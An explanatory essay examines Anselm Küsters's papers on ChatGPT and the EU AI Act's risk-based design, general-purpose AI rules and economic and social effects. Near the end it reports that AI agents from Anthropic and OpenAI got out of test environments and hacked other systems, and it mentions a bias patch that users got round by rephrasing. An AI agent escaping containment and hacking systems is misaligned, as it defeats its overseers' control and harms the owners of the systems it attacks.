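# Anselm Küsters on ChatGPT, generative AI and the design of the EU AI Act

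## The draft AI Act, ChatGPT and Küsters's papers

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of member states' ministers adopted it in 2024. In between, the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes text on request about almost any subject.

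Anselm Küsters, head of digitalisation at the Centre for European Policy (cep), a German think tank, wrote about ChatGPT while the AI Act was still being negotiated. In *ChatGPT erfordert mehr digitale Mündigkeit* ("ChatGPT requires more digital maturity"), Küsters (2023) asked how Europe could use and regulate such systems to gain their economic benefits while limiting their dangers. He used "digital maturity" to mean informed and technically reflective use of the tools by the general public. About six weeks earlier, in *AI as Systemic Risk in a Polycrisis*, Küsters (2022) had criticised how the draft law sorted AI systems by risk.

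### The 2021 draft

The draft regulated the uses of AI and mostly left the underlying technology alone. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* defended this as proportionate because the draft would place heavy burdens only on systems likely to pose high risks to safety or fundamental rights. Other systems would face very limited transparency duties or none.

The draft banned the uses of AI at the top of the scale. Public authorities, for example, could not score people's trustworthiness from their social behaviour and then put them at an unjustified disadvantage ("social scoring"). High-risk systems came next. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official summary of the draft, gives exam scoring as an example. Below these were systems subject only to transparency rules. The provider of a chatbot had to make sure that people knew they were dealing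 with a machine, unless that was obvious. The draft imposed no requirements on the remaining systems, which included spam filters and, according to the Parliament's summary, the vast majority of AI systems.

The third class is often called "limited risk", a term Küsters also uses. His cep colleagues Harta and Kullas (2021), in *Europäisches Gesetz über künstliche Intelligenz*, instead called the transparency duties independent of risk, because they apply to a chatbot whatever other class it falls into. A chatbot that interviewed job applicants would have to identify itself and also meet the high-risk requirements.

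A system could enter the high-risk class by two routes. It might be a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needed an outside safety check under EU law, such as a medical device or a lift. Or it might serve a listed application in one of eight areas:

- biometric identification
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services such as credit
- law enforcement
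- migration and border control
- the courts

The Commission could later add applications within these eight areas if they carried a comparable risk, but adding a ninth area would require new legislation.

On this second route, a system's class depended on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops the system and puts it on the market. The draft called a professional user the "user", which the adopted Act changed to "deployer". For example, the high-risk duties don't apply to a program that ranks texts by how well they fit a description if it is sold for sorting customers' e-mails. The same program becomes a high-risk system if the provider sells it for ranking job applications.

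Harta and Kullas write that before selling a high-risk system, a provider would have to train it on representative and complete data, document it, build in automatic logging and a way for a person to stop it, and set up a system for managing risks over its whole life. Accuracy would also be measured against the system's intended purpose. In most cases the provider would check its own compliance. Fines for the most serious breaches would be up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover.

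A year before Küsters wrote on the Act, Harta and Kullas, writing for the same institute, thought the strict rules for high-risk systems appropriate. They liked the short list of applications because many AI systems are used in both risky and harmless settings, and the list spared the harmless uses the cost of compliance. They objected to self-assessment and to a definition of AI so broad that it included ordinary software that had been in use for years.

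A chatbot that can draft a love poem, a job reference or a police report has no single intended purpose that could determine its risk class. A law that classifies systems by purpose must therefore either wait until someone puts the chatbot to a listed use or treat the underlying technology as risky in all its uses.

### How a large language model works

ChatGPT runs on a large language model. At bottom, as Küsters explains, a language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Given "The cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to every word that might follow, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and begins again with the longer text. Paragraphs and whole essays come about in this way. (Strictly, the units are "tokens", which are often pieces of words.)

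The probabilities come from pre-training. Developers run a very large body of text through the model and adjust its parameters, the strengths of the connections between its artificial "neurons", until it predicts well which words follow which. Newer models also compute a set of numbers for each word, called an embedding, that depends on the words around it, so "bank" gets different numbers next to "river" than next to "loan". Küsters traces the underlying idea, that a word's context often reveals its meaning, back to Ludwig Wittgenstein.

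Küsters attributed the recent progress mainly to size. His table of models starts with Google's BERT of October 2018, at 0.3 billion parameters, and reaches 540 billion with Google's PaLM of April 2022. It lists ChatGPT with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion words of training text, the same figures as for GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced in May 2020.

A pre-trained model can continue text but does not yet hold a conversation particularly well. To improve this, developers fine-tune it by training it for a limited number of further rounds on new data chosen for the task. OpenAI took one of its GPT-3.5 models, whose training had ended in early 2022, and fine-tuned it for dialogue. It also used people's feedback on the answers to make harmful and false ones rarer.

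Küsters wrote that the technical goal of a language model is to give high probabilities to grammatically and semantically correct sentences, which is different from giving the best or most truthful answer. He relied on Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, who held that every application of such a model, however versatile, rests on producing statistically likely continuations of word sequences. If a user asks for a source on an obscure point of law, the model may supply an author, a title and a year in the right format, because texts of that kind usually contain them. The prediction step does not check that the article exists. Küsters also linked this property to the model's strengths. Because the model composes from probabilities and does not simply copy, it can write something new as well as something false.

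Shanahan also makes an observation that matters for the law: a strong enough model can handle many tasks that require intelligence in a person by predicting the next word. The same model can summarise a contract, fix a program and answer a medical question by continuing a text, without anyone having built it for any of these tasks. Developers have since added web search and further training on problems with checkable answers, but the models still work by predicting the next word.

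### The legislative calendar

After the Commission proposes such a law, the Council and the Parliament each settle on a position. They then negotiate a common text with the Commission in meetings known as trilogues. The AI Act was about halfway through this procedure when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. More than a million people tried the chatbot within days.

The Council adopted its position on 6 December, less than a week after ChatGPT's release. The ministers' officials had drafted it before the release; the compromise text that Küsters cites is dated 25 November. The text mentioned general-purpose AI but left the detailed rules to a later Commission act. As late as February 2023, Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) wrote in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* that AI regulation, in the EU and beyond, had dealt primarily with conventional models, not large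 generative ones.

The Parliament took longer, which gave it time to react. Its position of 14 June 2023 included duties for "foundation models", its term for broadly trained models on which other systems are built. In December 2023, the negotiators reached a political agreement that included separate rules for general-purpose AI models. The Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and the European Union (2024) published it in the Official Journal on 12 July.

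Küsters published both of his papers on the draft after the Council had adopted its position but before the Parliament had adopted its own. In the first, from December 2022, he addressed his requests to the Parliament by name. That paper concerns predictive AI, such as software for detecting card fraud or directing police patrols, and does not mention ChatGPT.

### Küsters and cep

Küsters's curriculum vitae, *Dr. Anselm Küsters*, published by Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, lists first degrees in economics and in history and German literature from Heidelberg, a master's in economic history from Oxford, a master's in European law from Würzburg and a doctorate in history from Frankfurt. He joined cep in 2022 as head of its department for digitalisation and new technologies, so the two papers date from his first year or so there. He is not a computer scientist, but he had used language technology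 in his research. One of his studies used computer analysis of 1,009 speeches by members of the European Central Bank's Executive Board to see how they drew on lessons from history.

Küsters is still at cep. In August 2026, his affiliated researcher profile at the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Theory, *Dr. Anselm Küsters*, listed him as cep's Scientific Director for the Nordic Countries and Head of the Department of Digitalisation and AI. He also held an interim professorship in digital humanities at Stuttgart from April 2025 to March 2026. The cep department page, *Digitalisation & New Technologies*, lists fair competition and human dignity as the department's main concerns.

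cep is a non-profit institute with offices in Freiburg and Berlin and sister institutes in Paris and Rome. It declares its outlook on the last page of its papers. In the German version it judges EU policy independently of special and party interests, from a generally pro-European standpoint and on the "ordnungspolitisch" principles of a free, market-based order (translated from the German). The English version speaks more simply of "the principles of a free-market economic system". The German word carries more than that. Ordnungspolitik is the doctrine that the state should set general rules for the economy, above all rules that keep competition open, and then leave the outcomes to competition. It comes from ordoliberalism, a school of thought that economists and lawyers founded in Freiburg in the 1930s.

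Küsters wrote his doctoral thesis as a historian of ordoliberalism, tracing how far its ideas had entered the Commission's decisions and the courts' rulings on competition law. That work does not in itself make him an adherent, but the December 2022 paper argues in ordoliberal terms that lawmakers should set "framework conditions" that prevent damage to society as a whole, and that the market can then sort the sensible prediction tools from the others. The subtitle of the January paper uses the German term, "Rahmenbedingungen", and the paper's five proposals for regulation are meant as such a framework.

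### The texts

The January paper exists only in German, according to cep's short English notice of it, *Chat GPT requires more digital maturity*. English readers can instead read Küsters's article "ChatGPT requires greater Digital Literacy" on the website Common Ground of Europe. The December paper has a shorter companion article on the same site, Küsters's *Systemic risk from AI during a polycrisis*, and another in German in the newsletter Tagesspiegel Background.

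Küsters returned several times to generative AI, which produces text or images. Küsters, Réau and colleagues considered it in *The Threat of Digital Populism to European Democracy*, an October 2023 study of online politics. The 2024 texts include one on competition between suppliers of generative AI and one on language technology in business, cep's *Sprachtechnologie als Wettbewerbsvorteil der EU*. *AI is Disrupting Education* (Küsters, 2024) covers schools, universities and research.

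| Date | Title | Series | Language | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2022 | *AI as Systemic Risk in a Polycrisis* | cepAdhoc 15/2022 | English | none |
| 27 January 2023 | *ChatGPT erfordert mehr digitale Mündigkeit* | cepAdhoc 1/2023 | German | none |
| 10 October 2023 | *The Threat of Digital Populism to European Democracy* | cepStudy | English title | Camille Réau, Victor Warhem, Eleonora Poli |
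| 13 February 2024 | *Resisting or Rebooting the Rise of the Robots?* | cepStudy | English title | not listed |
| 12 March 2024 | *Competition in Generative Artificial Intelligence* | cepInput | English title | not listed |
| 5 April 2024 | *Anticipating AI Instead of Preventing It* | cepInput Special | English title | not listed |
| 16 April 2024 | *Sprachtechnologie als Wettbewerbsvorteil der EU* | cepInput | German | not listed |
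| 13 August 2024 | *AI is Disrupting Education* | cepInput 10/2024 | English | none |

The dates from October 2023 to April 2024 come from cep's list of Küsters's publications. That list leaves out co-authors, including the three who worked on the populism study, so "not listed" does not mean that Küsters wrote alone. It also puts the December 2022 paper four days earlier than the date on the paper.

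## Whether a law organised by use can cover a general-purpose system

Küsters first doubted the use-based risk approach in the December 2022 paper, because of predictive AI rather than chatbots. A predictive program learns patterns from past data, so it works only while the world resembles that data. He argued that the world stops resembling it in a "polycrisis", the economic historian Adam Tooze's word for several shocks that interact and do more harm together than separately.

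His clearest example comes from early 2020. The American company FICO sells banks software for detecting card fraud, and the software had been trained on data from people who shopped mostly in person. When lockdowns moved shopping online, it recommended refusing millions of legitimate purchases. The problem develops more slowly in police software. A district with few patrols produces few charges, so the program sends still fewer patrols there, even if the district has a railway station or power plant.

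### A crisis switch for the high-risk class

Küsters concluded that a purely risk-based approach might not be enough, because nobody can know a system's overall risk. But he was willing to work within that approach, and wanted more systems to count as high-risk whenever economic or political conditions suggested that training data no longer reflected reality. In a war or a pandemic, for instance, all "limited-risk" systems, which normally have only transparency obligations, would also have to meet the high-risk requirements.

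Küsters did not say who would declare the crisis. The omission matters because, on his own account, Europe was already in a polycrisis when he wrote. A measure triggered by war or pandemic would have applied continuously since early 2020. In practice, the proposal comes close to permanently enlarging the high-risk class.

Firms would also struggle to comply in time. FICO's trouble began within weeks of the first lockdowns, but the adopted Act gave providers of most high-risk systems two years to prepare. Retraining would not have helped much, since nobody has representative data on a crisis that has just begun. Küsters thought it practically impossible to update data often enough, and he conceded that small firms could not easily hire the necessary lawyers and computer scientists. He proposed no transition period. Of the requirements for high-risk systems, human oversight and monitoring are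 the most likely to help at short notice.

His example of the limited-risk class also fits his evidence poorly. That class covered chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition. The 2021 draft already classed credit scoring and predictive policing as high-risk. Card-fraud detection was in the lowest class, and his example would have left it there. The adopted Act exempts financial fraud detection from its high-risk entry on credit scoring.

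Lawmakers did not take up the crisis switch. The closest provision in the adopted Act requires the European Commission to carry out a routine review of the list of high-risk uses every year, as the Commission explains in its guidance (European Commission, 2025).

### The case for covering language models

The idea that nobody can know a system's overall risk applies better to ChatGPT than to fraud detection, because a bank at least knows what its fraud software is for. In January 2023, Küsters welcomed the plan to bring language models into the Act as general-purpose AI.

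People can use these models for many different tasks. Even experts do not know what really happens inside them, and companies that offer access over the internet withhold the full model weights, so outsiders can hardly examine the models. If the Act left such models out, legal responsibility would shift from developers to users, which would weigh heavily on small European firms and start-ups. The Act should therefore cover these models.

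The argument depends mostly on the point about responsibility, which Küsters took from the Dutch organisation ALLAI. The models' versatility and opacity are reasons for someone to examine them, but not for making the developer responsible. Boine and Rolnick (2023) give that reason in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*. To use such a model lawfully for a high-risk purpose, a firm or public body would need the training data, to check whether they represent the people concerned, and technical information for the required documentation. In most cases it would also have to fine-tune the model. A local school authority is unlikely to manage any of this alone.

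Not all start-ups agreed with Küsters about their interests. The lobby group Allied for Startups argued in *AI Act & startups* that duties for the "initial" providers would raise costs and barriers to entry. Both views can be right, because a start-up that trains its own model bears the cost of such duties, while one that rents a model gains from them. In early 2023 far more firms could afford to rent a model than to train one, which favours Küsters's view.

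### What the Council had decided

Küsters doubted that the Act as it then stood would bring concrete rules soon, because the Council had left them to the Commission. He also reported that lawyers thought it impossible to manage the risks of every possible use of a general-purpose system.

Boine and Rolnick trace how the Council changed its position more than once. Under a November 2021 draft, a general-purpose system had no intended purpose and should not, as such, trigger any duties. In May 2022, under the French presidency, the ministers' officials reversed this and applied most of the high-risk requirements to such systems. Even then, the Council of the European Union (2022) defined a general-purpose system by what its provider intends it to do, which is to perform functions such as translation or question answering that apply in many contexts.

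The final version, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), kept the requirements but delayed them. Article 4b would require any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system, or as part of one, to meet an adapted form of the high-risk requirements. The Commission would specify the adaptations in an implementing act, a detailed regulation under the main law, within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. The Act would still classify these systems by use, but their "intended purpose" would mean any possible high-risk use rather than their actual use.

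Küsters described the delay correctly but was less exact about the scope. He wrote that the requirements would apply to models that people use for high-risk applications, but the Council's wording covered every model that could be used this way. He also left out the exemption in Article 4c, which Bitkom, a German association of technology companies, describes in its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022). A provider could avoid Article 4b by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it was invalid if the provider had sufficient reason to expect misuse. A provider that learned of misuse had to act against it. Bitkom opposed covering general-purpose AI at all and objected to leaving such a central question to the Commission.

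It is unclear how much the exemption would have mattered. Boine and Rolnick, writing about the May 2022 draft, expected providers simply to rule out high-risk uses in their terms. But Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Theresa List, the lawyers whom Küsters cites, expected that the good-faith condition would usually prevent providers from using the exemption (*Understanding and Regulating ChatGPT, and Other Large Generative AI Models*, Verfassungsblog, 2023). They were probably right about ChatGPT, because a company whose chatbot gains a million users within days can hardly claim that none of them will use it to sort job applications.

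Without the exemption, a provider would have had to list all possible applications, consider the risks of each to every fundamental right, and plan countermeasures. Hacker, Engel and List wrote that this "borders on the impossible", and that it becomes harder the more capable the model is. Their objection depends on the Commission passing on the requirements more or less intact. The Council had told the Commission to take technical feasibility into account, so the implementing act might have been milder.

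### Rules for the application or for the model

Hacker, Engel and List wanted the full high-risk rules to apply only to firms that actually use a model for a high-risk purpose. In their January Verfassungsblog post, they compare the model to a screw. They argue that if ordinary screws had to be fit for combat aircraft, nobody could afford them for furniture, so the aircraft maker must ensure that its screws meet the stricter standard. The post did propose some duties for all large models, including reports on performance and on harmful content found during development. In the longer paper of February 2023, Hacker, Engel and Mauer also wanted regulation to concentrate on high-risk applications and leave the pre-trained model mostly alone.

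The comparison with screws is only partly right. An aircraft maker can measure a screw's strength. A firm that rents a language model can test the model's answers, but it cannot inspect the training data or repair a fault in the model.

Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos took the opposite view in *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, also from February 2023. They thought the risk-based approach was too limited for generative AI because these systems have no fixed context of use and reach enormous numbers of people. They suggested making general-purpose AI its own risk category and monitoring it for systemic risks, as EU law already did for very large online platforms. Küsters took a position between the two. Like Helberger and Diakopoulos, he wanted the law to cover developers, but he relied on Hacker and his co-authors when he warned that the Council's method would not work.

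Henning Vöpel, cep's director, made a broader criticism in August 2023. In his essay for the collection *Chancen und Risiken von Künstlicher Intelligenz für die deutsche Wirtschaft* (Vöpel, Bertschek and colleagues, 2023), he called a static approach to regulation not very robust against such a fast-moving technology. He wanted to control the risks of developing AI while leaving room to experiment with its applications. The evidence he gave was mistaken. He wrote that the Commission had presented its draft in early 2023 and had to withdraw it when "ChatGPT-4" appeared, but the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, as his own list of references shows, and never withdrew it. Vöpel cites a joint article with Küsters here, but that article dates from 8 March 2023, six days before OpenAI released GPT-4.

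The Parliament's late addition of foundation models gives Vöpel's criticism some support, since the 2021 text had a gap. It also shows that legislators could fill the gap before the law was finished.

### A CV-screening tool under four texts

Suppose a developer trains a large language model and sells access to it. A start-up in Freiburg uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applications, and sells it to an employer. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use in all four versions of the Act.

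| Version | Model developer | Start-up | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | No specific duties | All duties of a high-risk provider | Follow the instructions, monitor the tool, keep logs |
| Council, 2022 | Inform the start-up; later, meet adapted high-risk requirements; neither after a valid exclusion of high-risk uses | The same | The same, with competent staff for oversight |
| Parliament, 2023 | Meet duties for every foundation model, whatever its use | The same | Also assess the effects on fundamental rights |
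| Adopted Act | Document every general-purpose model and inform firms that build on it; more duties for systemic risk | The same | Also inform staff representatives and applicants |

The start-up's position hardly changes. The institutions disagreed mainly about how much help the start-up would get from the developer.

Under the 2021 draft, the start-up would have depended on whatever the developer chose to reveal. It could swap the names on otherwise identical CVs and see whether the ranking changed, but the cause of any change might lie in training data that only the developer knew. The Council would have obliged the developer to cooperate, while protecting its trade secrets. But a developer that validly excluded high-risk uses would have been exempt from all of Article 4b, including the duty to cooperate.

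The Parliament no longer tied the developer's duties to hiring or any other use. Boine and Rolnick list what every provider of a foundation model would have owed, including:

- reduction of foreseeable risks, with independent experts involved
- checks on data sources for bias
- testing for performance and safety throughout the model's life
- documentation that lets downstream firms meet their own duties

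They thought some of this unachievable. The Parliament wanted "appropriate" predictability, for example, and nobody could make such a model predictable.

In the adopted Act the developer has fewer general duties, but they include providing documentation for downstream firms. A July 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also requires the start-up and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the start-up needs to comply. This applies even to general-purpose models under an open-source licence. For the start-up, lawmakers therefore largely met Küsters's concern about responsibility.

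The AI Act's rules do less for an employer who pastes job applications straight into a general chatbot instead of going through a start-up. Someone who uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can legally become its provider and take on all of a provider's duties. The company behind the chatbot must then supply documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. This exception is similar to the Council's exemption but narrower, and the clause itself contains no good-faith condition. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* still treats responsibility in such cases as an open question. Responsibility could still shift from developer to user in these cases, as Küsters feared.

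### A separate layer for models

General-purpose AI was among the most disputed subjects of the final negotiations. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes a 36-hour session that ended in a compromise on 8 December 2023. The negotiators dropped the term "foundation model" and distinguished models from systems. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and fit into many products. A general-purpose AI system, such as a chatbot, is built on such a model.

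Providers of all general-purpose models have basic duties, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act, in the Future of Life Institute's published copy, defines systemic risk by a model's "high-impact capabilities" and either its reach or its effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

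To identify these models the Act uses training compute, the total number of calculations that go into training. Above 10^25 floating-point operations it presumes systemic risk. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. With the figures Küsters gives for ChatGPT, this comes to

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10^23,

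about a thirtieth of the threshold. The largest model in his table, Google's Minerva, reaches roughly a quarter of it. None of the models he surveyed in January 2023 would have met the presumption, though outside estimates put GPT-4, released less than seven weeks later, above the line.

Compute is a rough measure of capability, since better data or methods can make a smaller model just as capable. Providers may contest the presumption, and the Commission may designate models below the threshold or change the threshold. The power to change it addresses part of Vöpel's complaint about static rules.

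These rules depart from the use-based design more than they repair it. The developer of a very large model owes the additional duties before anyone has chosen a use, and even if every later use is harmless. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide by an association of privacy professionals, describes the rules as a different regulatory approach from the rest of the law. Supervision differs too. During the negotiations, the presidency of the Council of the European Union wanted a central AI Office to supervise the models and national authorities to supervise the systems. The use-based design still remains, because the CV-screening tool is high-risk on account of what it is for. Nathalie Smuha, a law scholar at KU Leuven, can therefore still call the Act product safety legislation "at heart" in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

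The separate layer also came sooner than the Council's plan required. Its duties for models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Under that plan, the Commission would have had to adopt its implementing act only by February 2026, 18 months after the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

### Enforcement in 2026

The Commission gained its powers to enforce the model duties a year later, on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The high-risk duties were due to start on the same day, but the July amendment postponed them. As of December 2026, the developer in the CV example is therefore subject to enforcement, while the start-up's high-risk duties have not yet started.

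The Act's first big test may fall outside hiring and the other uses it lists. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

An agent under test has no customer and perhaps no intended purpose yet, so the 2021 draft had no class for it. The case supports Küsters's view that a purely risk-based approach might not suffice, but for a different reason. He worried about outside shocks that make a system unreliable, whereas here the danger came from the system's own actions. The European Commission holds that the Act's definitions of systems and models cover agents.

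It is less clear whether they cover agents before release. The IAPP guide notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this puts such tests beyond the law. But the Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess dangers that may come from a model's development, as well as its sale or use. The exclusion would be of little help to the companies if the escaped agents ran on models already on sale. If the models were unreleased, the Commission would probably have to rely on that reference to development.

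## What Küsters expected for Europe's economy and society

Küsters wanted the law to leave room for the economic gains he expected from language models. ChatGPT was only two months old in January 2023, so his evidence for those gains was thin. It came mostly from consultants, news reports and early users, along with two studies of professional exams.

### Where the gains would come from

The most discussed use was search, where a chatbot could answer a question in fluent text instead of a list of links. Küsters noted that two companies, You.com and Neeva, were testing this, and that Google's chief executive had called back the founders to help revise its AI strategy. He wrote that users would get a complete text "with the right answer" (translated from the German), which fits poorly with his later discussion of errors. Microsoft could also build a model into Word to summarise documents, or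 into e-mail programs to complete sentences.

For programming, he pointed to GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code as the programmer types. Andrej Karpathy, formerly head of AI at Tesla, had written on Twitter that Copilot produced about 80% of his code with about 80% accuracy, so he mostly gave instructions and edited. That is one expert's impression, but it was right about the direction of change. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, with a success rate of about 50%. Most of METR's tasks involve software.

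In medicine, Küsters wrote that ChatGPT had reached the pass mark in all three parts of the US medical licensing exam without special training. Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, more cautiously put it "at or near" the pass mark. In a larger test, reported in *Analyzing Question Characteristics Influencing ChatGPT’s Performance in 3000 USMLE®-Style Questions*, ChatGPT answered 57.7% of practice questions for one of the three parts correctly, just below the pass mark of about 60%. The next model, GPT-4, scored well above that, averaging 86% according to *Performance of GPT-4o and o1-Pro on United Kingdom Medical Licensing Assessment-style items*.

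The legal evidence was weaker at the time. In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, Bommarito and Katz (2022) tested a model closely related to ChatGPT on the multiple-choice part of the US bar exam. They tried seven ways of asking the questions, and the model scored highest, at 50.3%, when asked to rank its top three answers. This was twice the score expected from guessing but well below the students' average of 68%. The model reached a passing rate in two of the seven subjects, evidence and torts. Küsters left out the scores and reported only the prediction that a model would soon pass this part of the exam.

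The prediction was sound, though researchers later disputed how well GPT-4 had done. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) recounts that Katz and others placed GPT-4 near the 90th percentile on the whole exam. A reanalysis by Martinez put it at the 68th percentile among July candidates and the 45th among qualified lawyers. On the written parts, it reached only the 15th percentile among qualified lawyers. Lawyers spend more of their time writing than answering multiple-choice questions, so the multiple-choice score probably overstated how useful the model would be in a law office.

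### Complement or replacement

Küsters thought ChatGPT was more of a complement, which makes workers more productive, than a substitute, which does their work instead. He drew this conclusion from customer service, where a model can give an employee information during a call. But so far, he wrote, only people had convincingly understood customers' concerns and especially their feelings.

By the end of the paper, he had extended the claim to human labour and creativity in general and called fears of replacement misplaced. His evidence for this was that the songwriter Nick Cave had disliked a song ChatGPT wrote in Cave's style.

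The claim's weakness is that it depends on the model's shortcomings. If firms need people because the technology makes mistakes, they will need fewer people as it improves. A technology that complements workers by making them more productive can also eliminate jobs. If six clerks with a chatbot can answer as many letters as ten did without one, the firm needs four fewer clerks unless more letters arrive.

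cep was less reassuring in English. According to its short notice of Küsters's paper, generative AI will make the work of journalists, copywriters and scientists easier "or perhaps even replace them completely".

In an April 2024 paper for cep, Küsters cited a case that counts against his earlier claim that AI would complement workers. According to the payment company Klarna, its ChatGPT-based assistant had taken over the work of 700 full-time employees within a month. The assistant worked in customer service, the field on which he had based that claim. The same paper describes an experiment in which recruiters assessed CVs with the help of AI. Those with poorer AI tools judged more accurately than those with better ones, because they made more effort.

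American data partly support him. The complement claim has held up better for the labour market as a whole than for the occupation it came from. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, HRD America reported, so nothing close to a general replacement of workers has happened there. However, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios. They attribute the gap to hires that firms never made, and they name AI only as a possible cause. Goldman Sachs sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design and customer service, among other fields, Fortune reported in December 2026.

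### A review of 150 errors

Küsters thought that most press reports dwelt on ChatGPT's successes, so he looked at its failures himself. This review is the paper's one piece of original evidence. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had opened a public database of errors with several colleagues in early January 2023 and invited anyone to contribute. By the middle of the month it held 150 reports, and Küsters went through all the descriptions. Most reports concerned ChatGPT. Most of the errors belonged to one of four categories, or to a mixture of them:

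- false information
- faulty logic
- faulty mathematics
- faulty reasoning about the physical world

ChatGPT had, for example, made up four female US presidents and miscounted the letters in a word. It had also claimed that pouring a cup of water from a tall glass into a wide pot increases the amount of water.

The counts cannot show how often ChatGPT was wrong, because contributors chose what to send in, the database accepted only failures, and there was no figure for how many questions people had asked in total. They also don't show that ChatGPT was worse than other models, since it was the one everybody was trying out. Davis entered about 40 of the first hundred reports himself, many of them examples that other people had posted online, so the mix of categories partly reflects what he found interesting.

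Davis and his co-founder Gary Marcus acknowledged such limits in their announcement, *Large Language Models like ChatGPT say The Darnedest Things*. They called their categories "rough, arbitrary, and incomplete" and admitted that not every example was fully compelling. They also warned that the same question could get a correct answer one time and a wrong one the next. The database does show how varied the errors were, and Küsters mostly used it for that.

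Models have since far surpassed the mathematical entries, one of which was a bogus proof of Fermat's last theorem. In December 2026 Anthropic published a proof by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

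False answers have been harder to eliminate. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the figure in late October was 4%. These figures don't measure how often a model fails to answer correctly. Küsters attributed ChatGPT's errors to next-word prediction. Both models predict the next word, yet one guesses far more often when it does not know the answer, so the way developers train and tune a model must matter a great deal too.

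### From faulty text to social harm

Küsters feared that language models would worsen environmental damage, inequality and social fragmentation, and that criminals would use them. He described the steps that would lead to each harm, and the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

Training a model takes specialised chips, electricity and sometimes months of computing. The electricity causes emissions, and the expense leaves the market to a few firms with a lot of capital. Küsters gave the example of Google's BERT, which took 79 hours and $4,000 to $12,000 of cloud computing to train. Many university departments could afford that, so the example understates his point. By the rule of thumb for training compute given earlier, ChatGPT needed more than a thousand times as much calculation as BERT, which would put a single training run in the millions of dollars. In April 2024 he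 added that a single answer takes far less energy than training, but with enough users the total can soon catch up.

Küsters traces bias to a model's developers and training data. If neither properly represents a minority, the model may play down or misstate that group's views and experiences. One early entry in the error database showed ChatGPT treating "scientist" as a job for white men. OpenAI quickly patched this, though a patch of this kind changes only the model's answers and not its training data. Marcus and Davis found that users could get round the patch by rephrasing the request, and that it also led to absurdly cautious answers.

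Küsters expected language models to increase political polarisation. The models make convincing text easier to produce, so propagandists could create more of it and spread it quickly across platforms. Readers would not notice that it was false and would pass it on. These distorted claims would then strengthen the "filter bubbles" in which people mostly meet views like their own. Küsters cited a study by OpenAI, Georgetown and Stanford researchers who expected language models to be very useful to propagandists. Keeping the best models private would not prevent this, he noted, because propagandists could use open-source ones.

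Küsters based the claim that readers do not notice on an early version of an experiment with scientific abstracts. In *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts*, Gao, Howard and colleagues (2023) took 50 recent papers from five leading medical journals and had ChatGPT write an abstract for each from its title and the journal's name. Four members of the team then judged 25 abstracts each. For each paper, a virtual coin toss decided which of two reviewers saw the real abstract and which the generated one.

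The reviewers recognised 34 of the 50 generated abstracts (68%) and wrongly suspected 7 of the 50 real ones (14%). They were right 77 times out of 100, where guessing would give about 50. A detection program did better, catching 86% of the generated abstracts and wrongly flagging 6% of the real ones. Plagiarism software did not help because the text was new. The invented patient numbers were plausible, with larger groups for common diseases than for rare ones.

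Gao and colleagues think their experiment probably understates the problem, because the reviewers knew that some abstracts were fake and the team used only ChatGPT's first attempt at each. But the experiment tested only whether trained readers can spot generated text, not whether people believe and share it or change their politics as a result. Küsters conceded that polarisation predated ChatGPT. He also hoped that informed use of the same tools might open up echo chambers, but he did not explain how.

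Küsters argued that a model that helps programmers also helps people with little skill to write malicious code, and that one that writes good letters can write deceptive e-mails. The security firm Check Point had demonstrated both, and had found in underground forums the first cases of criminals using OpenAI's tools. These findings did not show how much such misuse added to existing crime.

### Dependence on foreign models and the turn to adoption

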